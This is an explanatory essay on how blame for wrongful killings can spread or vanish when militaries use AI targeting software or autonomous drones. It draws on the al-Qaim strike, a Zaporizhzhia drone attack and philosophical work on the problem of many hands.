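# Deniability and diffused blame when lethal decisions are attributed to machines

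## What the argument says and the ideas needed to judge it

Armed forces use software to find, rank and recommend targets, and some weapons can select and attack a target without further human action. When a strike using these systems kills the wrong people, it is harder to work out who must answer for it, because a machine did part of the work that people used to do. Critics of military AI argue that this difficulty benefits the armed force. If investigators, courts or the public attribute a lethal decision to a machine, the organisation behind it may escape some of the blame, whether or not it planned to. This protection is *institutional cover*. The cover argument is that using machines gives an organisation this protection, and that the organisation then has less reason to avoid wrongful killing.

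In an invented example, an air force is watching a town behind enemy lines. Its software detects that vans come to a workshop only at night, as they do at two known weapons stores, and lists the workshop as a possible target with a score of 87 out of 100. An analyst who has forty such entries to review before the end of a shift spends two minutes on this one and passes it on. A major sees a satellite image, the score and an estimate that no civilians will be present, and approves the attack. The bomb kills nine people who had come to collect their generators.

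Everyone involved can offer a true defense. The major followed the procedure. The analyst passed on what was on the screen. The company that built the software sold a ranking tool under a contract which states that humans decide. The general demanded eighty new targets a week but had never heard of the workshop. An inquiry that accepts all four defenses will find nobody responsible, while one that stops at the major may blame the wrong person.

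### The stages of a strike

A strike passes through roughly six stages, and software can enter at every one.

| Stage | What has to be settled | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | What to watch and record | Scan satellite images for changes, track phones, translate intercepted messages |
| Identifying | Who or what this is | Match a phone to a name, recognise objects in video, score a person's likely membership of an armed group |
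| Selecting | Which possible targets to pursue | Rank them and suggest how to strike |
| Approving | Whether the attack is lawful and worth making | Produce the summary and the casualty estimate that the approver reads |
| Attacking | When to release the weapon or call it off | Guide the weapon or, in some weapons, choose the target |
| Assessing | What the strike hit and whom it killed | Compare images from before and after |

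A *nomination* is a possible target that software or an analyst puts forward for approval. Mistakes made before a nomination are hard to see afterwards. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer from Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, follows a fictional attack in which an automatic translation of a text message contains the words "launching soon" and sets off an emergency protocol. A scoring system then gives the phone's owner seven out of ten, its threshold for classing someone as an enemy fighter. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. By the time command signs off, the doubtful translation and the statistical guess have become an intelligence report.

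These tools are attractive because they are fast. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform, takes in more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in Iran, said in a statement carried by DefenseScoop that such tools do in seconds what used to take hours or days.

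Fixed sites chosen long in advance go through a slower process. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a target list compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise and human reviewers check again 24 to 48 hours before an attack. In this account, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. But Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* later relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Software can affect a decision even when it raises no alarm, if people trust it as a check.

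Official doctrine also starts earlier than the table does. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the Joint Targeting Cycle, which opens with the commander's objectives and then moves through developing targets, analysing the available means, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. In the invented strike, the general's weekly demand for targets belongs to that opening phase, and it had shaped the analyst's options before any software ran.

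### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a human to approve. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes the same distinction in its *Frequently asked questions*, as does the draft definition under discussion at the United Nations, which depends on whether a human user intervenes between identifying a target and engaging it. The workshop strike involved only a decision-support system.

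Dorsey argues that this classification has made decision-support systems look safer than they are. Officials assume that a human will catch the machine's errors, but in recent conflicts these systems have helped select and nominate targets. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, goes further and calls the distinction superficial in practice. Often all that separates the two kinds of system is a person subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

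The objection is a good one about safety, but the distinction still matters for blame. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision is to launch it, and investigators naturally look to whoever made it. With decision support, a human always gives approval later, and an institution can point to that approval. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, suggests that responsibility may in some cases be harder to apportion for a joint decision by human and machine than for a decision to deploy a fully autonomous weapon.

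### Five senses of responsibility

Disputes about strikes often go wrong because the parties use "responsible" in different senses, and judging a strike requires five of them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between causing an outcome, holding a role, being legally liable, and having the capacity to understand and control one's conduct. It also reports later work that treats answerability as a separate sense.

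*Causal responsibility* means having helped to bring about the outcome, and it does not imply blame. The software, the analyst, the major, the pilot and the general all have this kind of responsibility.

*Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a post. The major had a duty to check the target, the company to test its product, and the general to give analysts enough time.

*Moral blame* requires more. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal link with some control over the outcome, the ability to know and consider the likely consequences, and the freedom to choose otherwise. A major who could see only a score and one image may not meet the knowledge condition. Most philosophers think today's computers cannot bear moral responsibility.

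*Answerability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those entitled to ask. A person can have this duty without having done anything wrong. Records help, but they are not enough to fulfil it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a human being to answer for the consequences. A perfect log of the workshop's score would not settle who owes the families an explanation.

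*Legal liability* is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Liability and blame don't always coincide, since some laws make a producer pay without proof of fault, and some careless conduct breaks no law. The ICRC holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, but this leaves open which human is responsible.

None of these is a fixed quantity that people must divide among themselves. The earlier Stanford entry quotes the philosopher John Ladd as making the point that one person's responsibility does not rule out that of others. If the major was at fault, that does not reduce the general's fault.

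The central difficulty is that an organisation can give someone a role by putting their name on a form, but it cannot give them the knowledge and freedom that blame requires in the same way. *Nominal responsibility* is responsibility assigned to a person who lacked the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. *Genuine responsibility* belongs to a person who could understand, refuse and change the decision, and who must answer for it. Many proposals for ensuring that the person assigned responsibility genuinely has it use the phrase *meaningful human control*, meaning that a weapon's effects should respond to human reasons and trace back to a person who understands the system and their own role in using it.

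### The cover argument

The argument has four premises.

1. A machine contributes to a decision to kill.
2. Its contribution lowers the blame that people receive for a wrongful death, or hides who earned that blame.
3. The institution therefore pays less for wrongful killing, whether in prosecutions, compensation, lost careers or lost reputation.
4. It then has less reason to take care.

Writers stress different parts of this chain. Filler focuses on how commanders perceive their decisions, and compares AI to "a kind of moral car wash" because the layers of computation and confidence scores let leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) focuses on the state, and argues that spreading responsibility among designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders becomes a way to evade it. Heidy Khlaaf,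 chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticises the official case for speed, which she calls "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" in AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*.

The premise about blame contains two claims. The first is that people may judge a commander less harshly because a machine took part, which experiments can test. The second is that the machine may make it impossible to find out who was at fault, which depends on records and investigations. Filler suggests that a machine could instead make fault easier to establish, because a system that logs the information considered and the options rejected could leave better evidence against a commander than human memory does. Whether it does depends on who keeps the log and who may read it.

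Attributing a lethal decision to a machine can reduce the consequences for an institution only if it would otherwise have faced some. Holland Michel warns that debate about military AI tends to assume the technology will disrupt a working system of accountability, when existing systems are already deeply imperfect. If an armed force rarely punishes anyone for killing civilians, blaming a machine can do little to reduce punishment. The cover argument is therefore strongest where accountability exists but is fragile.

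The step with the weakest support is the claim that people take less care when they expect less punishment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues in general terms that developers lose an incentive for caution when they expect nobody to go to prison for a system's decisions, as do organisations that authorities struggle to fine. This inference about incentives is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements of conduct in war. Commanders also avoid wrongful strikes because such strikes waste weapons, create enemies and trouble the people who order them.

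Better software would not refute the argument. As Holland Michel notes, a technology can reduce both the chance of unintended harm and the chance that anyone will answer for the harm that remains. Filler complicates the case for keeping such tools out of war by adding that a commander who refuses a system that could reasonably have spared civilians is responsible for that choice too.

### Three denials and three movements of blame

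*Deniability* is the ability to deny a fact, or to deny control over an outcome or fault for it, when no evidence plainly contradicts the denial.

Someone who says "We do not know whether a machine was used" is denying knowledge of a fact. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took this position on a 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Investigators can test the claim by looking for records and, if there are none, asking why.

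People who say "the machine did it" are denying that they controlled the outcome. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of public disputes over AI systems, found organisations portraying the AI as an autonomous agent accountable for its own outputs, and also passing responsibility to other parties. For example, the software company Workday, facing a discrimination lawsuit, argued that it only supplied tools and that employers made the hiring decisions. Testing a denial of control means asking who chose the system, who set its thresholds and who could have switched it off.

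Saying "a human approved it" denies that the system, or the organisation that adopted it, was at fault. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper was describing the campaign in general, not excusing a particular death, and his statement may well be accurate. But it leaves out how long the human had to decide, what they could see and how often anyone refused.

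Each denial tends to shift blame in a particular direction, though the correspondence is loose. Blame can move onto the machine, which cannot be punished and has no duty to explain its actions. It can move down to the operator, who becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. Or it can spread across many people through the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework for classifying failures of AI accountability, describes this spreading as dilution across roles, teams and levels of a hierarchy until nobody can be identified as answerable.

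The movements can also combine. Filler describes accountability concentrating at the bottom of an organisation and thinning out at the top. In the workshop case, the air force might discipline the major, blame a software fault for the rest and leave the general's target quota in place.

In all three movements, somebody deserves blame that does not reach them. In a *responsibility gap*, by contrast, a machine's action causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible for it. Filler denies that AI inherently creates such gaps, and attributes any gap in accountability to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice".

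The word "negligent" matters because cover can arise without anyone intending it. An air force may buy targeting software purely for speed. Holland Michel shows how blame can then disappear while everyone acts in good faith. It seems unreasonable to blame the operator, who could not have detected the machine's error, and unfair to blame the engineers, who did not know of the flaw. The death is recorded as a technical accident. An investigator can therefore find institutional cover without finding a plan to escape blame, and finding cover does not prove that there was a plan. Intent does affect how serious the wrong is. An organisation that chose a system because its workings would be hard to trace has done something worse than one that failed to foresee the problem, but the second loses its excuse if it sees how blame has disappeared and changes nothing.

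## Establishing what part the machine played

To judge whether blame has shifted to a machine, people need to know what the machine did, and that can be hard to find out. In the first known case in which the United States acknowledged killing a civilian in strikes that an official had linked to AI, the military's own statements do not settle what part the AI played.

### The killing of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

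On 28 January 2024 a drone attack on a base in Jordan killed three American service members. The United States retaliated on the night of 2-3 February against Iranian forces and allied militias in Iraq and Syria. US forces fired more than 125 precision munitions at more than 85 targets across seven sites in about thirty minutes, according to official statements collected by Airwars.

One of the places hit was al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border where armed groups kept weapons in a residential district. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) describes how Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, heard noise overhead and stepped out of his home. Within seconds, a missile destroyed a car beside him and killed him. His brother Anmar, a nurse, had to identify the remains, which took two days to gather.

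One local source listed al-Rawi among the dead of a militia brigade, but most sources, including people Airwars spoke to directly, said he belonged to no armed group. The American military eventually accepted that he was a civilian. On 31 December 2024, the *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) of CJTF-OIR, the US-led coalition against Islamic State, acknowledged two civilian deaths in a single entry covering al-Qaim and a second site in Syria. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) then listed one man killed at al-Qaim. The assessors had clear footage from airborne sensors, intelligence reports and imagery, but the unit involved interviewed no witnesses and did not visit the site. A payment to the family was "under consideration", but the family told Airwars they never received one.

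### Three official statements

Later in February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), spoke to reporters about the strikes. According to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets. The algorithms came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, and used computer vision to recognise objects in images. Moore said that CENTCOM used the algorithms to find possible targets but not to verify targets or release weapons, and that a human checked every step involving AI.

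Moore was describing the strikes as a group. Her account makes it likely that software helped find some of that night's targets, but it does not show which ones. The targets may also have come from more than one source, since an American official told the news outlet Arabi21 that aircraft hit a few that appeared only as the mission began.

Two years later Airwars and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error at al-Qaim. A spokesperson replied that after a comprehensive internal investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

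Both statements could be literally true, because investigators who never look for AI will find no indication of it. But the first suggests that somebody examined the targeting process closely enough to notice any use of AI, while in the second the command admits that it cannot tell whether AI was used.

The second statement removes nearly all of the first's value as evidence. Suppose an observer first thinks it equally likely that software did or did not help to find the al-Qaim target. If investigators detected AI in four out of five strikes that used it, and never reported it where it was absent, a finding of "no indication" would lower the probability that software helped from one half to one sixth. If investigators never check for AI, they will report "no indication" every time, and the probability stays at one half.

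Jessica Dorsey, the legal scholar whose work on targeting was described in the previous section, told The Independent that CENTCOM's answer implies the command keeps no record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind a strike. But another agency or a contractor may hold the records, or nobody may have searched for them. An investigator can distinguish these possibilities by asking which databases the command searched and who holds the others.

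Missing records don't prove that AI was involved, either. Prospect magazine wrote that Airwars had "confirmed" the use of AI targeting in this strike, but Airwars itself wrote only that its investigation "appeared" to have identified the first such case.

Even proof that Maven found the target would not show that it caused the death. Al-Rawi died because he was next to a car that the missile hit, and no published evidence suggests that software mistook him for a fighter. If there was an error, it may have been in the estimate of who was nearby. CENTCOM told The Independent that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate, which forecasts harm to civilians. If that is right, the planners either accepted a risk to bystanders or followed the procedure and still failed to foresee it. An investigator therefore has to establish separately whether anyone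 used a system, what it contributed, and whether a different output would have changed the result.

### Why harm assessments leave the software out

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. The main reason is the question assessors start from, which, according to the Department of Defense, is whether US operations "more likely than not" killed or injured civilians. To begin, they need a date, time and place, some sign of harm, and some sign that American forces may have caused it. An assessor can match a death to an air strike without learning how the target was chosen.

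The rules allow a wider inquiry. One stated purpose of an assessment is to identify the causes of harm, and a commander can order a fuller investigation if questions remain. The Department of Defense's instruction on civilian harm, *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), also requires a central data platform that includes operational data relevant to "whether or how civilian harm occurred". Software that proposed the target is relevant to how the harm occurred. But a general duty to collect relevant data will preserve a software log only if somebody decides that the log is relevant.

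Recent public reporting follows the old pattern. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), issued under the Pentagon's new name, attributes 153 deaths to three air strikes in Yemen in 2025. Each entry gives the type of operation, the sources assessors used and the decision on payment. No entry mentions whether software helped select the target, and the report gives no new information about al-Qaim.

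Few people remain at the Pentagon to ask what part the machine played. In Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026), current and former staff say the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection mission by about 90% by the start of the war in Iran, leaving only a handful of people to monitor harm.

### What the geospatial agency's label covers

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and runs Maven's image-recognition tools, discloses some uses of AI to its readers. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the agency's director in 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, describes a template that goes around every AI-generated intelligence product and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT", meaning geospatial intelligence. A matrix shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or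 both. Software fills in these details. Whitworth wanted commanders to be able to ask further questions when no person had worked on what they were reading.

Such a label would help an investigator who had the original product, but it is attached to a piece of intelligence, not to a strike. If an analyst copies a location from a labelled image into a target file, the label helps later only if it is copied too. The label covers the NGA's own products, but a target may also pass through tools that other agencies or companies run. The NGA has not published the full text, and Whitworth's description does not mention a software version or a confidence score. The label also cannot show what the person approving the strike saw or did with the information.

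### What a usable record holds

A record of how the decision was made would close most of these gaps. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for documenting the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers in a form that outsiders can review. For a single strike, seven items would cover most of what the record needs. The right-hand column applies them to the invented bombing of the workshop.

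| Item | What it helps to settle | In the workshop strike |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Whether a known fault or recent update affected the output | The release and settings in use that night |
| Inputs | Whether the data were wrong, old or too thin | Sightings of the vans, and the two weapons stores used for comparison |
| Confidence score | How strongly the software rated the target, and on what scale | 87 out of 100, and what that number measures |
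| What the approver saw | What the approver could have known | One image, the score and an estimate of no civilians |
| Time spent | Whether anyone had a chance to check | Two minutes by the analyst, plus the major's time |
| Changes made | Whether people corrected the output or passed it on | None by the analyst |
| Name and authority | Who approved, and what they had the power to refuse | The major, with the limits of the major's authority |

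A score means little without the other items. According to Airwars, Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. The same score might be much less trustworthy in one place than in another, so investigators need to know how the software had performed in similar conditions.

A log needs to record the date of each input and any warnings attached to it. In the case of the bombing of a school at Minab in Iran, analysts reportedly knew that parts of the target database were out of date. A log that contained only the final coordinates would leave out that crucial fact.

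If investigators have the software version and its inputs, they can rerun the software without a doubtful item to see whether the workshop would still have been on the list. They should also keep the original output, because some systems, including large language models, can give different answers to the same request.

The approver's screen matters because a commander's legal responsibility depends partly on what the commander knew or should have known. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that more complex interaction between people and machines makes it harder to trace what information was available and what someone ignored. It concludes that this makes legal responsibility harder to attribute but does not remove it. A saved copy of the screen cannot show what the major noticed, but it does rule out a later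 claim that the major was shown more or less information than the screen displayed.

### Secrecy, burden and sealed logs

Armed forces have good reasons not to publish all this. Inputs can reveal what a satellite can see or which phones an agency has tapped. An enemy who learned the scoring rules could hide weapons from the software, or make a civilian building look like a weapons store. Contracts can also limit disclosure. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) lists the way companies license these systems as an obstacle to transparency.

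Keeping records also takes work. Software can save its own version, inputs and score with little effort from staff, much as the NGA's label fills itself in, but only people can explain why they changed or accepted a recommendation. If a force processed 5,000 targets a day, as Maven reportedly can, a thirty-second note on each would take about 42 staff hours a day. People in a hurry might also paste the same sentence into every note, which would lengthen the file without making it more informative.

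A record can exist without being public, which is the best reply to the secrecy objection. The force can seal the record when the decision is made and let cleared inspectors open it after a death. To guard against tampering, it can compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and deposit the code with an outside body the same day. American policy, in DoDI 3000.17, already requires a data platform that allows for special handling of classified data, and the duty to assess harm applies however sensitive an operation is.

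Sealing works only if someone outside the chain of command can break the seal. In September 2026 three US senators called for wider public disclosure of findings on reported AI failures and for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate them, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Access is a concern because ten lawmakers had already asked the Pentagon why it did not cooperate with an inspector general's inquiry into civilian protection, Salon reports.

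Secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the simplest fact, which is whether software helped find a target. CENTCOM's technology chief volunteered that information about more than 85 strikes within weeks of their taking place. It is hard to see how disclosing it about one of those strikes two years later would endanger anyone.

### The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian investigators learned more about the machines used in a drone attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 than the public has learned about the one in the al-Qaim strike, even though they had no access to Russian records. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their findings, which The New York Times reported in August. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and about six flew together without transmitting radio signals. Investigators recovered small Nvidia computers from drones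 of this type. Officials said the memory was unencrypted and held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of target the system had learned to recognise.

The code is the most important part of this evidence. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a missing antenna would not by itself prove that a drone chose its own target, because it might have been following a fixed route. The code suggested that the software looked for objects such as propane tanks once the drone reached the area.

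It is less clear which drone the code came from. Meduza reports that officials said they read the computer of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says the computers came from the wreckage of other Russian drones. Times reporters photographed two computers from other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that both computers were its products. Code from another drone of the same model is good evidence of how the model works but weaker evidence of what one particular drone did on 6 July. The description of the code also comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is a party to the war.

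The findings do not support the idea that the machine acted alone. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes deaths believed to have occurred "without a human in the loop", but according to The Insider, operators had directed the drone to a particular gas station. Somebody had also trained it to look for propane tanks. The software's part was to pick the final aiming point, which the drone did not reach. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. As at al-Qaim, how the machine found its target does not fully explain why these people died.

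The contrast comes partly from where the evidence is stored. An autonomous weapon carries its software to the place it attacks, where the other side may recover it, whereas decision-support software stays on servers that the attacking force or its contractors control. Encryption could have blocked access to the evidence in the Ukrainian case as well. None of these accounts describes a log of what the drone's camera detected that day or names the person who chose the gas station.

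### Traceability is not yet accountability

In Zaporizhzhia, investigators can describe the computer and what the code searched for, but no one has answered for the deaths. The victims' families have no Russian commander to question and no body that can compel a reply. In the al-Rawi case, the American military did acknowledge the death, in a two-line letter of condolence to the family signed by a general, but the letter did not explain how the strike came about.

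A person can also be accountable for an outcome when no log records any action by them. Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when the crew's negligence causes a collision, but who is still answerable for the ship and for how well the crew was prepared. By the same reasoning, a commander cannot escape responsibility for a strike by showing that the software worked as designed at every step.

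A record leads to accountability when someone with the power to act on it requires those involved to explain its contents. Otherwise a complete file may protect the organisation, which can present it as proof of care, and may direct attention to whoever is named in the last field. In the workshop strike, that is the major, and none of the seven items would record the general's weekly quota.

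## Dividing the outcome among the people who contributed

A full record of the workshop strike might list nine contributors, from the worker who labelled the software's training images to the minister who authorised the campaign. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many people "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone, both distort what responsibility means.

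### Why blaming the top or blaming everyone fails

Superiors cannot fully control the people below them, so a rule that always blames the most senior person will often blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. The rule can also protect subordinates who were at fault. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the search for others at fault often stops there. If the general made such a statement about the workshop, the air force might never ask who tested the software.

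Blaming the organisation as a whole is more reasonable, because an air force can pay compensation and change its procedures, which no analyst can do. Thompson does not object to fining an organisation or condemning its conduct, but it is a mistake to hold only the organisation responsible. Either all its members would then be equally guilty or none would be, so an officer who protested against the target quota would be judged the same as the one who set it.

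### Thompson's two tests and the excuses that match them

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) applies two tests to each individual. The causal test is whether the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, which has a yes-or-no answer. The volitional test is whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion, both of which are matters of degree.

Officials who deny being a cause often say that someone else would have done the same thing. This is frequently true in a large organisation, where another officer can step into almost any post. But an inquiry that accepts the excuse from one person must accept it from each possible replacement, until nobody is responsible. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the example of two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim by holding fire, but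 each could have avoided being one of the killers.

Another causal excuse is "it's not my job". Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 1980 article, reports that Thompson accepts this excuse when the person's office is remote from the chain of events. Advisers cannot automatically use it, because their responsibility depends on how much influence they had. A military lawyer whose advice commanders always follow has a weaker claim to the excuse than one whose advice they routinely ignore.

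Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson would hold an executive responsible even for a particular mistake by a subordinate that the executive did not foresee, if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. The general had never heard of the workshop, but could have expected that analysts with forty entries to review in a shift would let some bad ones through.

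People who plead compulsion usually mean that they disliked their options. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice and is responsible for choosing well. Similarly, an analyst who had no power to reduce the workload may still have been able to write "building use not checked" on the entry.

Whether an investigator can assign responsibility depends largely on how they describe the outcome. They may be unable to find one person who caused "the deaths at the workshop", but easily find who failed to check what the building was for. Thompson recommends the more specific description, and applies the same approach to lasting practices, such as a habit of approving targets from a single image.

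Even so, the individual faults may seem too small to account for the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible case, because the people responsible for the crash do not seem responsible enough, even jointly, for all the damage. Thompson accepts that individual responsibility can fall short of the harm in this way, and proposes changing how organisations assign responsibility before the next disaster.

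### Designing responsibility in advance

Under Thompson's proposal, investigators first separate individual errors from defects in the organisation's structure. The organisation then appoints particular people to monitor that structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty and another disaster follows, they are answerable for the neglect, however many others contributed to the disaster.

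These overseers need independence, so that nobody can put undue pressure on them, and knowledge, so that they cannot plead ignorance. The two requirements conflict, because much of what an overseer needs to know comes from friendly colleagues inside the organisation. Thompson also concedes that the remedy for the problem of many hands adds more people, though with better-defined duties.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 avoided naming individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Its report stated that "information was not shared", but not who had failed to share it. Thompson argues that reformers therefore could not tell which posts to redesign. A finding that the workshop "was not adequately vetted" would have the same defect.

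An economic model in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2024) raises a problem for the proposal, because members of a team that is responsible as a whole can free-ride on its shared reputation. Declaring one person responsible can solve this, but only if everyone else in the team is protected from sanctions. An air force that applied this result might give its overseer a strong reason to be careful while protecting the general from sanctions. However, the model concerns incentives and does not show that the general would be blameless. An overseer who could not change the general's quota would also be only nominally responsible.

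### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and identified four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, ownership without liability, and blaming the computer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the list for machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data.

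The problem of many hands arises in software at several levels. No one person in a company makes all the decisions, different teams write different parts, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may have failed instead. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds Nissenbaum's observation that the designer is typically the one at fault, while the user directly causes the harm. In the workshop strike, an engineer may have introduced the flaw and the major ordered the attack, so neither obviously meets both conditions for blame.

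Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to an outcome. Some people choose the data and define the task, others select and train a model, and others test it and monitor it in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, and that model is itself the work of many people.

Bugs become a barrier to accountability when people treat them as natural hazards that no programmer could prevent. That excuse no longer holds once better tools make a type of error easy to find, because leaving it in the program is then negligent. Machine learning has strengthened the excuse, because some errors are now part of a system's expected performance. Cooper and colleagues imagine a 94%-accurate skin-cancer detector whose developers can describe any missed tumour as one of the expected 6%.

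A targeting tool with the same 6% error rate would make about 300 mistakes in 5,000 classifications. Its developers could have predicted that total but not which classifications would be wrong, and each mistake alone might look like bad luck. Cooper and colleagues insist that such an error rate results from human decisions, so the people who judged 6% acceptable must justify that judgement.

Ownership without liability means companies claim strong property rights in their software while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the harm it does. Cooper and colleagues add that firms now cite trade secrets when they refuse independent audits. The company behind the workshop's ranking tool could benefit both from keeping its test results secret and from pointing to the clause stating that humans decide.

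### Three mistakes and one wrong target

Suppose the software in the workshop strike scores each site and lists any that gets at least 80 points. The workshop would have scored 69, but three people each made a mistake that added 6 points. A labeller marked ordinary covered vans as military transport, a developer gave too much weight to visits at night, and an intelligence clerk left out a report that the workshop repaired generators.

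| Mistakes present | Score | Listed as a possible target? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | No |
| Any one | 75 | No |
| Any two | 81 | Yes |
| All three | 87 | Yes |

No single mistake would have put the workshop on the list, but any two were enough to bring the score to 81. All three people made a mistake, so each can truthfully say that correcting their own would not have kept the workshop off the list. An investigator who asked only whether the workshop would have been listed *but for* each person's act would conclude that nobody caused the listing.

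Braham and van Hees avoid this result with a test from legal theory called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without it. Given the rest of the score, the labeller's and developer's mistakes were together enough to list the workshop. The developer's mistake alone would have given a score of 75, too low to list it. The labeller's mistake was therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other two.

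The test fits ordinary judgements about rescues. If three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough, all three helped. *Being implicated* describes the opposite case, where three passers-by ignore the cries of a man trapped under a beam that any two of them could have moved. None of them could have saved him alone, yet all three seem to deserve indignation over his death.

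Although each mistake added the same number of points, the three people are not equally to blame. Suppose the labeller followed written instructions without knowing what the images were for, the clerk forgot the report, and the developer saw the night-visit rule fail in tests but left it in. The labeller then has a good excuse, the clerk was careless, and the developer is the most at fault. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004) notes that calling one official more responsible than another does not mean dividing compensation in proportion to responsibility.

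The officer who chose the threshold of 80 also contributed, because the threshold determined how many errors by other people it took to produce a wrong target. At 75, a single mistake would have been enough to list the workshop, and at 85 it would have taken all three. At 90, the workshop would not have appeared, though the list might also have missed some real weapons stores.

### Responsibility voids and fragmented responsibility

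Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, distinguish two situations that inquiries can easily confuse. In a *responsibility void*, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In *fragmented responsibility*, some of the people responsible answer for different features of the outcome. The developer might answer for the workshop's presence on the list, the major for the decision to attack without a further check, and the general for the haste. An inquiry that looks for one person responsible for the whole outcome will find nobody, and may report a void where responsibility is only fragmented.

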